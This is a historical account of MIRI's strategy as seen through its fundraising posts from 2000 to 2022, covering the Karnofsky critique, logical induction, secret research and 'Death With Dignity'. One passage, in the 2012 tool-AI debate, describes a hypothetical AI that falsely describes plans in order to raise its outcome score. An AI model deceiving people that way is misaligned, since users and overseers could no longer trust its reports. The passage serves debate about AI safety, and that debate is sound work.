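# MIRI's fundraiser and annual review posts as a record of its changing strategy

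## From the Singularity Institute to a mathematics research group, 2000–2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on what MIRI (2024) calls the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI. It was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. It has almost nothing to sell and no university to support it, so it depends on gifts and grants, and much of what outsiders know about its plans comes from its fundraising posts. MIRI publishes these on its blog, on LessWrong (a discussion site about reasoning and AI) and on the EA Forum, where followers of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible with limited resources, debate where money should go. The posts usually contain a review of the past year, a plan, a budget and a fundraising target. They are written to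 persuade donors, but readers can compare one year's goals with the next year's results, and MIRI sometimes makes the comparison itself, as in *2016 in review* (2017).

In these posts, superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Alignment, which MIRI called the "Friendly AI" problem in its early years, is the problem of making a powerful AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI fears that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would reshape the world to suit those goals, and that humans could not stop it.

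According to MIRI's January 2024 account of its history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into alignment and decided he had been completely wrong, and MIRI changed its focus around 2003. The rethinking may have started earlier, because Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, knew of in-depth public writing by MIRI on alignment dating from 2001. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people who cared about threats to human survival or wanted to train themselves to reason better. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on rationality and a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, which turned out to be surprisingly good outreach.

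### Karnofsky's criticism, 2012

People kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell what it thought of the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, answered on LessWrong that GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, though he considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

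Karnofsky disagreed partly with the institute's theory. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched on an AI whose goals it had formally argued were good for humanity, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He reasoned that the programmers might have formalised the wrong values, that the AI's model of the world might be flawed, and that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

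He preferred what he called tool AI. An agent, in his terms, calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but only displays the result, as Google Maps ranks routes and leaves the driver to pick one. Nearly all existing software separates calculating from acting, so he saw no reason why advanced AI could not do the same, and he complained that the institute had published practically nothing about tool AI. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, for instance because specialised AI would have transformed the world first.

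The rest concerned the institute as an organisation. Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success. Staff and supporters believed they were more rational than other people, but he saw no good evidence for this. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than the theory they said was vital. In 2009 someone had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, whose budget that year was $541,080.

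Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, had read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and conceded its criticism of the institute's past competence. In the comments under the post, he recalled that he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, and most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". Several people now checked the bank accounts regularly.

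Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser conceded nothing on tool AI. Yudkowsky argued that "just show me the plan" is simple only in English. A machine that chooses which plans to display needs a model of its user and a measure of what counts as a good answer, and the obvious measures go wrong. If it scores only the final outcome, for example, it might describe a plan falsely because acting on the false description leads to a higher score. He concluded that tool AI would require the same specialists to solve much the same problems. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated something like this in his post. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to race ahead would be unlikely to stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, and that the right response was to prevent people from launching unsafe systems at all.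 That proposal is closer to what MIRI campaigned for after 2023 than to anything it was doing in 2012.

Muehlhauser's explanation for the neglected theory was that a research team needed a few million dollars a year and gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had lacked both, so it had built an audience first.

### The turn to mathematics, 2013–2014

Within a year the Singularity Institute had stopped building its audience. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University and, as part of the deal, agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) explained that the new name was deliberately vague. Researchers had told it that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's activities can change. Its rationality training moved to a separate body, the Center for Applied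 Rationality, which left MIRI with only its research.

In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and noted that more prestigious research groups at Oxford and Cambridge were taking it up. It chose to focus its research on mathematics rather than forecasting or philosophy. Few people could do good work on AI strategy, and academics tended to ignore it because it rested on assumptions they did not share. Mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without believing anything about AI risk. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

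One such problem was the "Löbian obstacle". It concerns an AI that will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version is safe. If the new version reasons by the same rules of proof, the old one has to establish that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem, a 1950s result in mathematical logic, implies that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove this about itself in general. The AI therefore could not approve even a successor exactly as trustworthy as itself.

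MIRI started with cheap workshops, at about $5,000 each, and was not sure it would hire anyone. MIRI estimated in *2013 in Review* that it had produced roughly as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all previous years together. But newcomers to the workshops found it hard to contribute without tutorials and more time to think, according to *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). MIRI decided to write an overview of its technical agenda, pay for independent study groups, recruit, and fundraise heavily, with a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million for 2014.

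MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015). The two main drives used matching, in which a funder promises to match what others give, dollar for dollar, up to a cap. For MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (2014), Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall put up $200,000, and 116 donors claimed all of it. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reported a total of more than $400,000. In December the investor Peter Thiel offered $100,000 in matching money on top of $150,000 without conditions, and MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) reported that 83 donors claimed the full match. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who had given about $525,000 the year before, gave about $105,000. These five backers supplied about 45% of the year's contributions.

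Muehlhauser defended the shortfall by saying he had chosen to put recruiting ahead of fundraising. But he admitted that the research programme had grown less than he planned, because he had too few staff to launch new recruiting efforts. MIRI had gone from one full-time technical researcher to four by March 2015.

### Soares and the fundraisers of 2015

In 2015 Muehlhauser handed over to Nate Soares, a researcher who had joined the year before. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists changes during Muehlhauser's tenure, including the new name, the focus on research, and better relations with AI researchers and effective altruists. It also notes that people later credited him with turning the organisation around.

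Funding was now easier to find. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, for a grant competition on AI safety. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) announced that the organisation had won $299,310 of this money, including $250,000 for its own research over three years. In the same post, MIRI dropped donation matching for its summer fundraiser. GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had questioned whether matching worked, and MIRI acknowledged that most of its large donors would give anyway. It also disliked how matching drew attention away from its projects and towards the bargain between large and small donors.

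MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser gave donors a scale of funding levels rather than one matched target, and described how MIRI might grow at each level so that they could judge how fast it should expand. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) described the time as a critical moment for AI. *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (MIRI, 2015) reported that the drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, making it MIRI's biggest up to then. Nearly $90,000 arrived after the morning of the last day, when *Final fundraiser day* (MIRI, 2015) gave the total as $543,373 and announced three new full-time researchers, who would double the core team to six.

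Summer drives over the previous five years had averaged about $340,000, so dropping the match did no great harm. It is hard to conclude more, because a matched drive might have done just as well. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and Musk and Stephen Hawking were talking about AI risk in the press.

A December drive added $351,298 from 175 donors. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reported about $1.3 million in grants and contributions for the year, up from an average of $1 million. It said the next step, a team of about ten researchers, would cost close to $2 million a year by mid-2017.

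### Agent foundations and logical induction

These researchers worked on what MIRI called agent foundations, mathematical research on what it means for a system embedded in the world to reason, decide and keep its goals. Textbook theories of rational choice tend to leave out facts about real machines, such as that they are part of the world they reason about and have limited time to think.

Standard probability theory, for example, has no good way to represent doubt about mathematics. It assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows, so a mathematical statement gets probability 1 or 0 even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. A real machine has to guess, and MIRI called the problem of guessing sensibly "logical uncertainty". In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer, logical induction.

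The method treats probabilities as prices. For example, the statement that the googolth decimal digit of π is a 7 (a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros) is either true or false, but nobody can do the calculation. If a contract pays $1 when the statement is true, a system that prices it at 10 cents is in effect giving the statement a 10% probability. The system posts prices every day on more and more statements, while a slow theorem-prover settles them one by one in the background. A "trader" is a program that reads the prices and places bets. The system satisfies what Garrabrant and colleagues called the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader with bounded losses can make unbounded profits against its prices.

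Suppose the system prices every contract in an endless list of this kind at 20 cents, each about a digit of π too distant to compute in time. As far as anyone can tell, 7 turns up about one time in ten. A trader that sells one contract on each of 1,000 statements collects $200 and pays out about $100 as the theorem-prover settles them. If it keeps its bets small relative to its funds and continues down the list, its profits grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. A system that meets the criterion cannot allow this indefinitely, so in the long run its prices for such statements must settle near 10 cents.

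Similar arguments constrain the prices of related statements. If a statement and its denial cost 55 cents each, day after day, a trader can sell both, take in $1.10 and owe $1 whichever is true. Once the theorem-prover has proved a statement, its price must approach $1, since a trader who can buy a guaranteed dollar for 90 cents every day will also grow rich without limit. A bad price on a single day is allowed, because the profit from it is finite.

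The main limitation is that the guarantees hold in the long run and do little to constrain any particular day's price. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues gave is also much too slow for practical use. They had a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty and a proof that an algorithm could satisfy it. In 2016 a large potential funder was trying to work out how much that would help anyone to align an actual AI system.

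### Open Philanthropy's review and the 2016 fundraiser

Karnofsky was by then executive director of Open Philanthropy, and the review's conclusions were mainly his and those of two programme officers, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and got five items, four of them on logical uncertainty. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers, as did outside reviewers drawn from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth item, logical induction, was unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the group met for a full day to compare impressions.

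The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one notable exception, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflective reasoning in a theorem-prover. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also doubted the agenda's relevance, but more tentatively. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic.

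Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. Because MIRI said this in advance, it was not merely an excuse. But it also meant that donors could learn little about the research from a poor review, and Open Philanthropy had no compelling alternative test. The verdict is even harder to interpret because logical induction, which MIRI thought more impressive than its earlier results, was the only item that no outside academic had seen.

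Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, and decided against it because of the research. In favour of a smaller sum it cited its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment, and the value of having some people in the field who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. Some MIRI researchers had also begun a second agenda, closer to machine learning, which might turn out better. Part of the money was simply thanks for the time MIRI's senior staff had put into the review. Against all this Open Philanthropy set MIRI's thin contact with mainstream academia and a habit of undiplomatic communication, which it believed had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Two years on it would probably want a stronger case for the research, good results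 from the newer agenda, or some other fresh sign of impact. (In the event the renewal came sooner and was much larger: $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).)

MIRI (2016) publicly welcomed the grant as the largest it had yet received, and said the grant would help to double the research team again, along with a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson and continued support from other donors. In its fundraising post on the EA Forum, MIRI admitted that on some questions its public output lagged behind its private research, and named a shortage of technical writers as one of its main bottlenecks. This shortage hurt MIRI's fundraising because its biggest prospective funder judged it largely by written papers.

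The 2016 fundraiser ran from 16 September, ten days after the grant announcement, to 31 October. MIRI was spending roughly $2 million a year and had reserves of a little over a year's budget. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI could count on $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, which would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight support staff. The fundraiser's basic target was $750,000, and MIRI planned no others that year.

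The fundraiser progressed slowly until the final week, when donors nearly doubled the total. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reported $589,316 from 247 donors; a later update from MIRI (2016) gives $589,248 from 251. By either count, it was MIRI's second-largest fundraiser and fell about $160,000 short of its target. MIRI's best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. In the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter* (2016), MIRI said it had to close the gap within the next month to go ahead with its 2017 plans. Dewey and Beckstead, who had investigated MIRI for Open Philanthropy, were among those who recommended donating to it that winter. By 22 December, donations made in November and December had covered the shortfall. That fits MIRI's guess about timing, although donors had also just heard that its expansion depended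 on the money.

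## Unpublished research and its abandonment, 2017–2020

Early in 2017, MIRI's senior staff decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, might arrive sooner than they had thought. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives their reasons. AI was attracting more money and talent, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed at AGI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had also overtaken the best human Go players with fairly general methods and a great deal of computing power, which suggested that AI might need fewer conceptual breakthroughs than MIRI had assumed. Researchers still saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035, but on average they thought an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before.

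MIRI thought that if AGI came soon, existing groups would probably build it, and it would probably resemble existing machine learning. MIRI therefore sought closer ties with those groups. It also began exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017, partly because the results might speed up AGI and leave less time for alignment, and partly so that researchers would not have to weigh the dangers of each new result. Soares expected the public work to slow down. He predicted a 2 on MIRI's five-point scale for logical uncertainty and related problems, where MIRI had given itself a 5 in each of the two previous years.

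### The 2017 fundraiser

In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2017) said it wanted to hire about ten research staff, mostly software engineers, over the next two years. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, up from about $1.9 million in 2017.

MIRI also explained how it expected its research to help, reasoning backwards from a good long-term future. Such a future would require a stable period in which humanity could work out what it wanted. Before that, someone had to end the immediate danger of an AGI catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely way was for a cautious, well-run project to build an aligned AGI just capable enough for a few scientific and engineering tasks, and to use it to develop a technology that removed the danger. The project would need to understand how its system solved problems, and MIRI hoped its own research would point developers towards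 designs that made this possible. MIRI knew of no existing project that met its conditions.

MIRI set three targets for the fundraiser. The first, $625,000, would pay for its hiring plan in 2018 but not in 2019. The second, $850,000, would pay for both years. The third, $1.25 million, would let it hire about twice as fast or offer higher salaries. MIRI raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target.

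Cryptocurrency prices were near a peak that month, and MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that 66% of the money came in cryptocurrency. The largest gift was $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Three professional poker players supplied $300,000 in matching funds, also in cryptocurrency. An anonymous investor had already given $1.01 million in Ethereum's currency in May, and gave far more in 2021, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

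The targets came on top of Open Philanthropy's grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had been sceptical of MIRI's research in 2016, but had since received a very positive review of logical induction from an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Its technical advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

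Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget and, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), did not want to provide more. In 2017, its first instalment of $1.25 million made up only a little over a fifth of the roughly $5.8 million MIRI raised. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of the total.

### Deconfusion and the new research

MIRI described the new programme in November 2018. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called its purpose "deconfusion", which he defined as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

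Soares's example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused, and later ones, notably Georg Cantor, developed better concepts. In Cantor's theory, two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly. If you put eight new items at the front of an endless list, every old item moves down eight places, and the new list still pairs off with the old one. Subtraction goes wrong because it has no single answer. Removing all the positive whole numbers from the list of them leaves nothing, while removing only those above 8 leaves eight numbers, although you remove infinitely many both times. By the age of 20, Soares could think clearly about infinity without being as good a mathematician as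 Cantor, and he concluded that one person's deconfusion can spread to others.

Soares thought AI researchers, including himself, were still confused about words such as "optimization" and "aiming". AlphaGo, for instance, seems safe partly because it reasons only about a Go board, and some alignment problems arise only when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is reasoning about the real world, however badly, while a chess program with a perfect model of the board is not. Soares could not define the difference, and he doubted that anyone could aim a powerful AI precisely with concepts this vague.

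MIRI was dissatisfied with gradient descent, the method developers use to train most modern AI. A training program measures a system's errors on examples, slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce those errors, and repeats the process many times. The developers get a system that performs well without having to understand how it does so. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce an AGI that was good at its training tasks but pursued something else.

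MIRI was therefore looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", methods as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the start so that people could understand and align the result. The methods did not have to be faster or easier to use, and Soares warned that they would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be transparent, so that a person could follow them as thinking, without going back to older AI built on explicit symbols and rules. It planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously put into software. Soares described these goals but withheld the technical details of how the methods were supposed to work.

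MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that assigns every expression a type, such as a number or a list of numbers, and rejects programs whose types do not fit together. Type theory is the mathematics behind such systems. Richer forms of it let a programmer express a mathematical statement as a type and prove it by writing a program of that type. Haskell suited researchers who wanted to reason about their software with high-level abstractions, and it gave them clear feedback because code either passes the type-checker or fails.

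MIRI also thought its software work would allow it to grow. Agent foundations had depended on unusual mathematicians whose research taste closely matched MIRI's. The new work needed people to build programs that tested ideas, and to build the infrastructure for doing so quickly. Soares thought MIRI now understood the research area well enough to relax its standards on taste and make research progress with the work of good engineers. MIRI wanted people as capable as high-end Google programmers, but did not require a PhD or any experience in machine learning or research.

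### Nondisclosed by default

In the same post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that alignment work might help people build more capable AI. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and such research would be safe to publish. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which example MIRI's results would resemble, and finding out might take years.

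He admitted that the danger mattered less if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how others built it. This weakens part of MIRI's 2017 case for privacy. In a single post that year, MIRI said that AGI might come sooner and gave the risk of hastening it as a reason for privacy. Soares replied that MIRI's staff disagreed about timing, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

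The other reasons concerned the speed of research. Researchers who worried about helping AI developers avoided whole areas of thought, including some that might contain the best ideas. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Even when a worry turned out to be silly, they could now share the idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only before wider release. Soares also thought that explaining and defending early ideas was a distraction, and noted that many startup founders valued secrecy for similar reasons. The evidence for faster progress came from the researchers' own impressions, which outsiders could not check against results.

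Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little if MIRI kept its research private. He compared MIRI's ideas at the time to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could reasonably wait for the equations, he argued, and machine learning researchers had no practical use even for logical induction, which MIRI had published.

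Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would give less help to people working on the same problems elsewhere, and would get less criticism and advice in return. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support, and secrecy would also create social and logistical problems. MIRI planned to work on the recruiting problem, and Soares was not very worried about slowing outside researchers. He expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks in full. They had deterred MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but the windfall of 2017 had made money less of a constraint, which made it easier to do research that donors could not see.

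Under the policy, MIRI could still publish a result later or share it only with a group it trusted, and Soares accepted that useful findings would eventually have to reach people building AI. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations, some of it in public. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published "Embedded Agency", which recast the whole agenda as a single unsolved problem, how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of its own environment.

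### What donors could still judge

Donors could see MIRI's budget, its hiring and the research it published. MIRI opened its next fundraiser on 26 November 2018 with two targets (MIRI, 2018). The first, $500,000, would bring the year's income to the $4.8 million it expected to spend in 2019, and the second, $1.2 million, would keep pace with faster growth. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, which met only the first target.

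MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives a slightly later total of $951,817 from 348 donors for the five-week drive. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen, and cryptocurrency holders gave only about 6% of the money, while about 37% came from matching. MIRI had dropped matching from its own drive in 2015, but it was willing to compete for other people's matching funds. Facebook's $7 million matching pool ran out in the sixteenth second, by which time 11 MIRI donors had made 20 donations worth $40,072.

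MIRI had made two of its ten planned research hires when the fundraiser opened, and three by the end of the year. It had spent more than planned on other things, including workshops for programmers, internships and a new office. It spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, according to its *2018 in review* (2019), compared with the $2.8 million it had first projected.

The review also compared the year's published research with Garrabrant's predictions. The work fell short in three of five categories and matched the prediction in the other two. For example, he had predicted modest progress on how an agent can model a world that contains it, but reported limited progress. MIRI had kept more of its research private than he expected, however, and it warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what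 it would disclose, so donors lost one of the few tests that MIRI had set for itself in advance.

Soares cited MIRI's record as a reason to trust the organization. He credited MIRI with helping people understand that AI accidents were an important risk, stating problems such as the Löbian obstacle early, and developing logical induction and new theories of decision-making. He did not claim that his reasons should persuade every rational reader. The record showed that MIRI could produce original theory, but it was little evidence of whether the same people could build a replacement for gradient descent.

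One long-standing donor, who reviewed AI safety organisations every year on the EA Forum, found the policy very awkward. Insisting on results might push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas, but funding secret work on trust could mean paying for work that had failed, or for researchers who enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. Major donors could have inspected the research and vouched for it, but the reviewer knew of no such arrangement. The reviewer stopped giving to MIRI that year, citing the lack of disclosure and MIRI's large budget and reserves.

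Open Philanthropy gave more, awarding MIRI $2,112,500 over two years in February 2019. MIRI (2019) explained that a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers had set the amount by averaging its members' votes. A top-up in November brought the grant to $2,652,500. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and had relied on the committee's combined judgement. It gave the same explanation for its 2020 grant of $7,703,750 over two years. Other donors could infer that well-informed people thought MIRI worth funding, but could not learn what those people thought of the unpublished research.

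MIRI (2020) calculated that, with the remainder of the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy was now providing more than the half share it had aimed for in 2017, and it had less public evidence to judge by.

### The 2019 fundraiser

By December 2019 MIRI had nearly met its hiring goal. MIRI (2019) reported eight additional research staff, with a ninth due in February, for a team of 20. MIRI was spending around $6 million in 2019, although two years earlier it had projected $3.5 million for a year in which it made all ten hires. It expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020 and asked donors for $1 million, which would leave it with reserves for 15 to 18 months.

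Soares reported that research had gone more slowly than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress". He and his colleagues would stare at an obstacle for hours, realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away less confused. They might notice, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and similar relations, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but expected some reasonably soon. Donors had little except his impressions by which to judge progress, and a researcher can feel steadily less confused without getting closer to a working method.

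A reader on the EA Forum asked whether MIRI expected any large grants that its fundraising total did not show. MIRI (2019) replied that its reserve estimates included every grant it knew it would receive or thought very likely, but none whose award or size was uncertain. Four months later, MIRI received the $7.7 million grant, which it said put it in an unexpectedly good position.

### "Largely failed"

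Soares did not get the results he expected. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020) quoted him as saying that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Slow progress was part of the trouble, because Soares thought alignment research had a deadline and that a project moving too slowly to meet it should give way to one with a better chance.

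These three explanations suggest different lessons for other researchers. If MIRI had only executed the work badly, someone else might try again, but a flawed theory would be a reason not to. Outsiders could not help decide between the explanations without seeing the research, so the loss of outside criticism was more serious than it had seemed in 2018. MIRI did announce the failure itself, when few outsiders could have discovered it. That counts against the suspicion that it was using secrecy to hide a lack of results, although donors had by then paid for several years of work.

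Some of the project's staff left MIRI, and some turned to new experiments. Others tried to rescue the project, since many, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. MIRI considered housing several approaches or committing to an entirely new one. It remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, so it did not expect to join a more popular line of research.

Agent foundations work continued. Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", which treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Older models take that boundary for granted. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism". A standard Bayesian reasoner assumes that one of its hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses might all be false, as they may well be for any machine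 much smaller than the world it models.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 instead of the $6.8 million it had estimated, mainly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley and taken other COVID-19 precautions. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, more than two thirds of the year's income, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter. It still welcomed donations but would wait until its plans were more solid to make its case to donors.

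## Cryptocurrency gifts, open pessimism and the turn to policy, 2021–2024

Five months after MIRI admitted that its main research project had largely failed, it received the largest donation in its history. The anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had also given in 2017 donated 3,001 MKR, a token that gives its holders a vote in running a project on the Ethereum platform. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. Under the donor's terms, it could spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 starting in 2025.

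On 12 May 2021, the day before MIRI announced this gift, Vitalik Buterin made a surprise donation of $4,378,159 in Ethereum's currency. It was MIRI's third-largest contribution, after the anonymous gift and Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant.

The two gifts came to almost $20 million, and MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It also had funding from Open Philanthropy for 2020 and 2021, and its costs fell as it scaled back its research, reaching their lowest point in 2022. MIRI therefore held no fundraiser between 2019 and the end of 2024. Because of this, donors heard less about its plans and results. After December 2020 it published no general account of its strategy for three years, and in July 2022 it paused its newsletter for almost two years.

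### Without a plan

MIRI now had money but no main project. MIRI says that in 2021 and 2022 it looked for more promising plans and gave smaller-scale support to agent foundations and the 2017 research directions. It also helped set up a shared workspace for other groups concerned with AI risk, such as Redwood Research. Rob Bensinger, who did most of MIRI's communications work, wrote in 2022 that MIRI most wanted people with promising new ideas about alignment, and that such people seemed rare.

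MIRI also began to explain publicly how bad it thought the situation was. From November 2021 it published a series of long written conversations with people who disagreed with it to varying degrees. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) names Holden Karnofsky, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah among the participants. Yudkowsky said in one discussion that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He hoped for what he called a miracle, meaning that he might turn out to be wrong about the problem in a way that made it easier.

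On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong whose title announced a new MIRI strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of them earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% therefore earns as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. The first change saves far fewer lives on average, but Yudkowsky thought people would struggle to stay motivated if they measured their work by a probability that rounded to zero both before and after it.

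Yudkowsky spent most of the essay warning against things that desperate people might do. One was to adopt a scheme that probably would not work, on the grounds that everyone would die anyway if it failed. He replied that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He expected any surviving world to be one where people had kept facing the facts and so were ready to use unexpected luck. He also rejected lying to keep people calm, and extreme or unethical acts, which he said would not save the world in practice.

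The date made the essay hard to interpret. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the questioner to decide by working out what is true. Just before this, he explains that people who might react badly deserve an easy way to retreat, so the date gave them an excuse to dismiss the essay. Bensinger commented, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and this last answer were jokes and that the rest was sincere.

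Bensinger also distinguished the essay from an official plan. He said that much of MIRI's research leadership thought humanity's chances were very low and would make decisions accordingly, but that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. Its researchers were free to choose their own directions and did not have to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Five of them had answered a survey about a year earlier, and they put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

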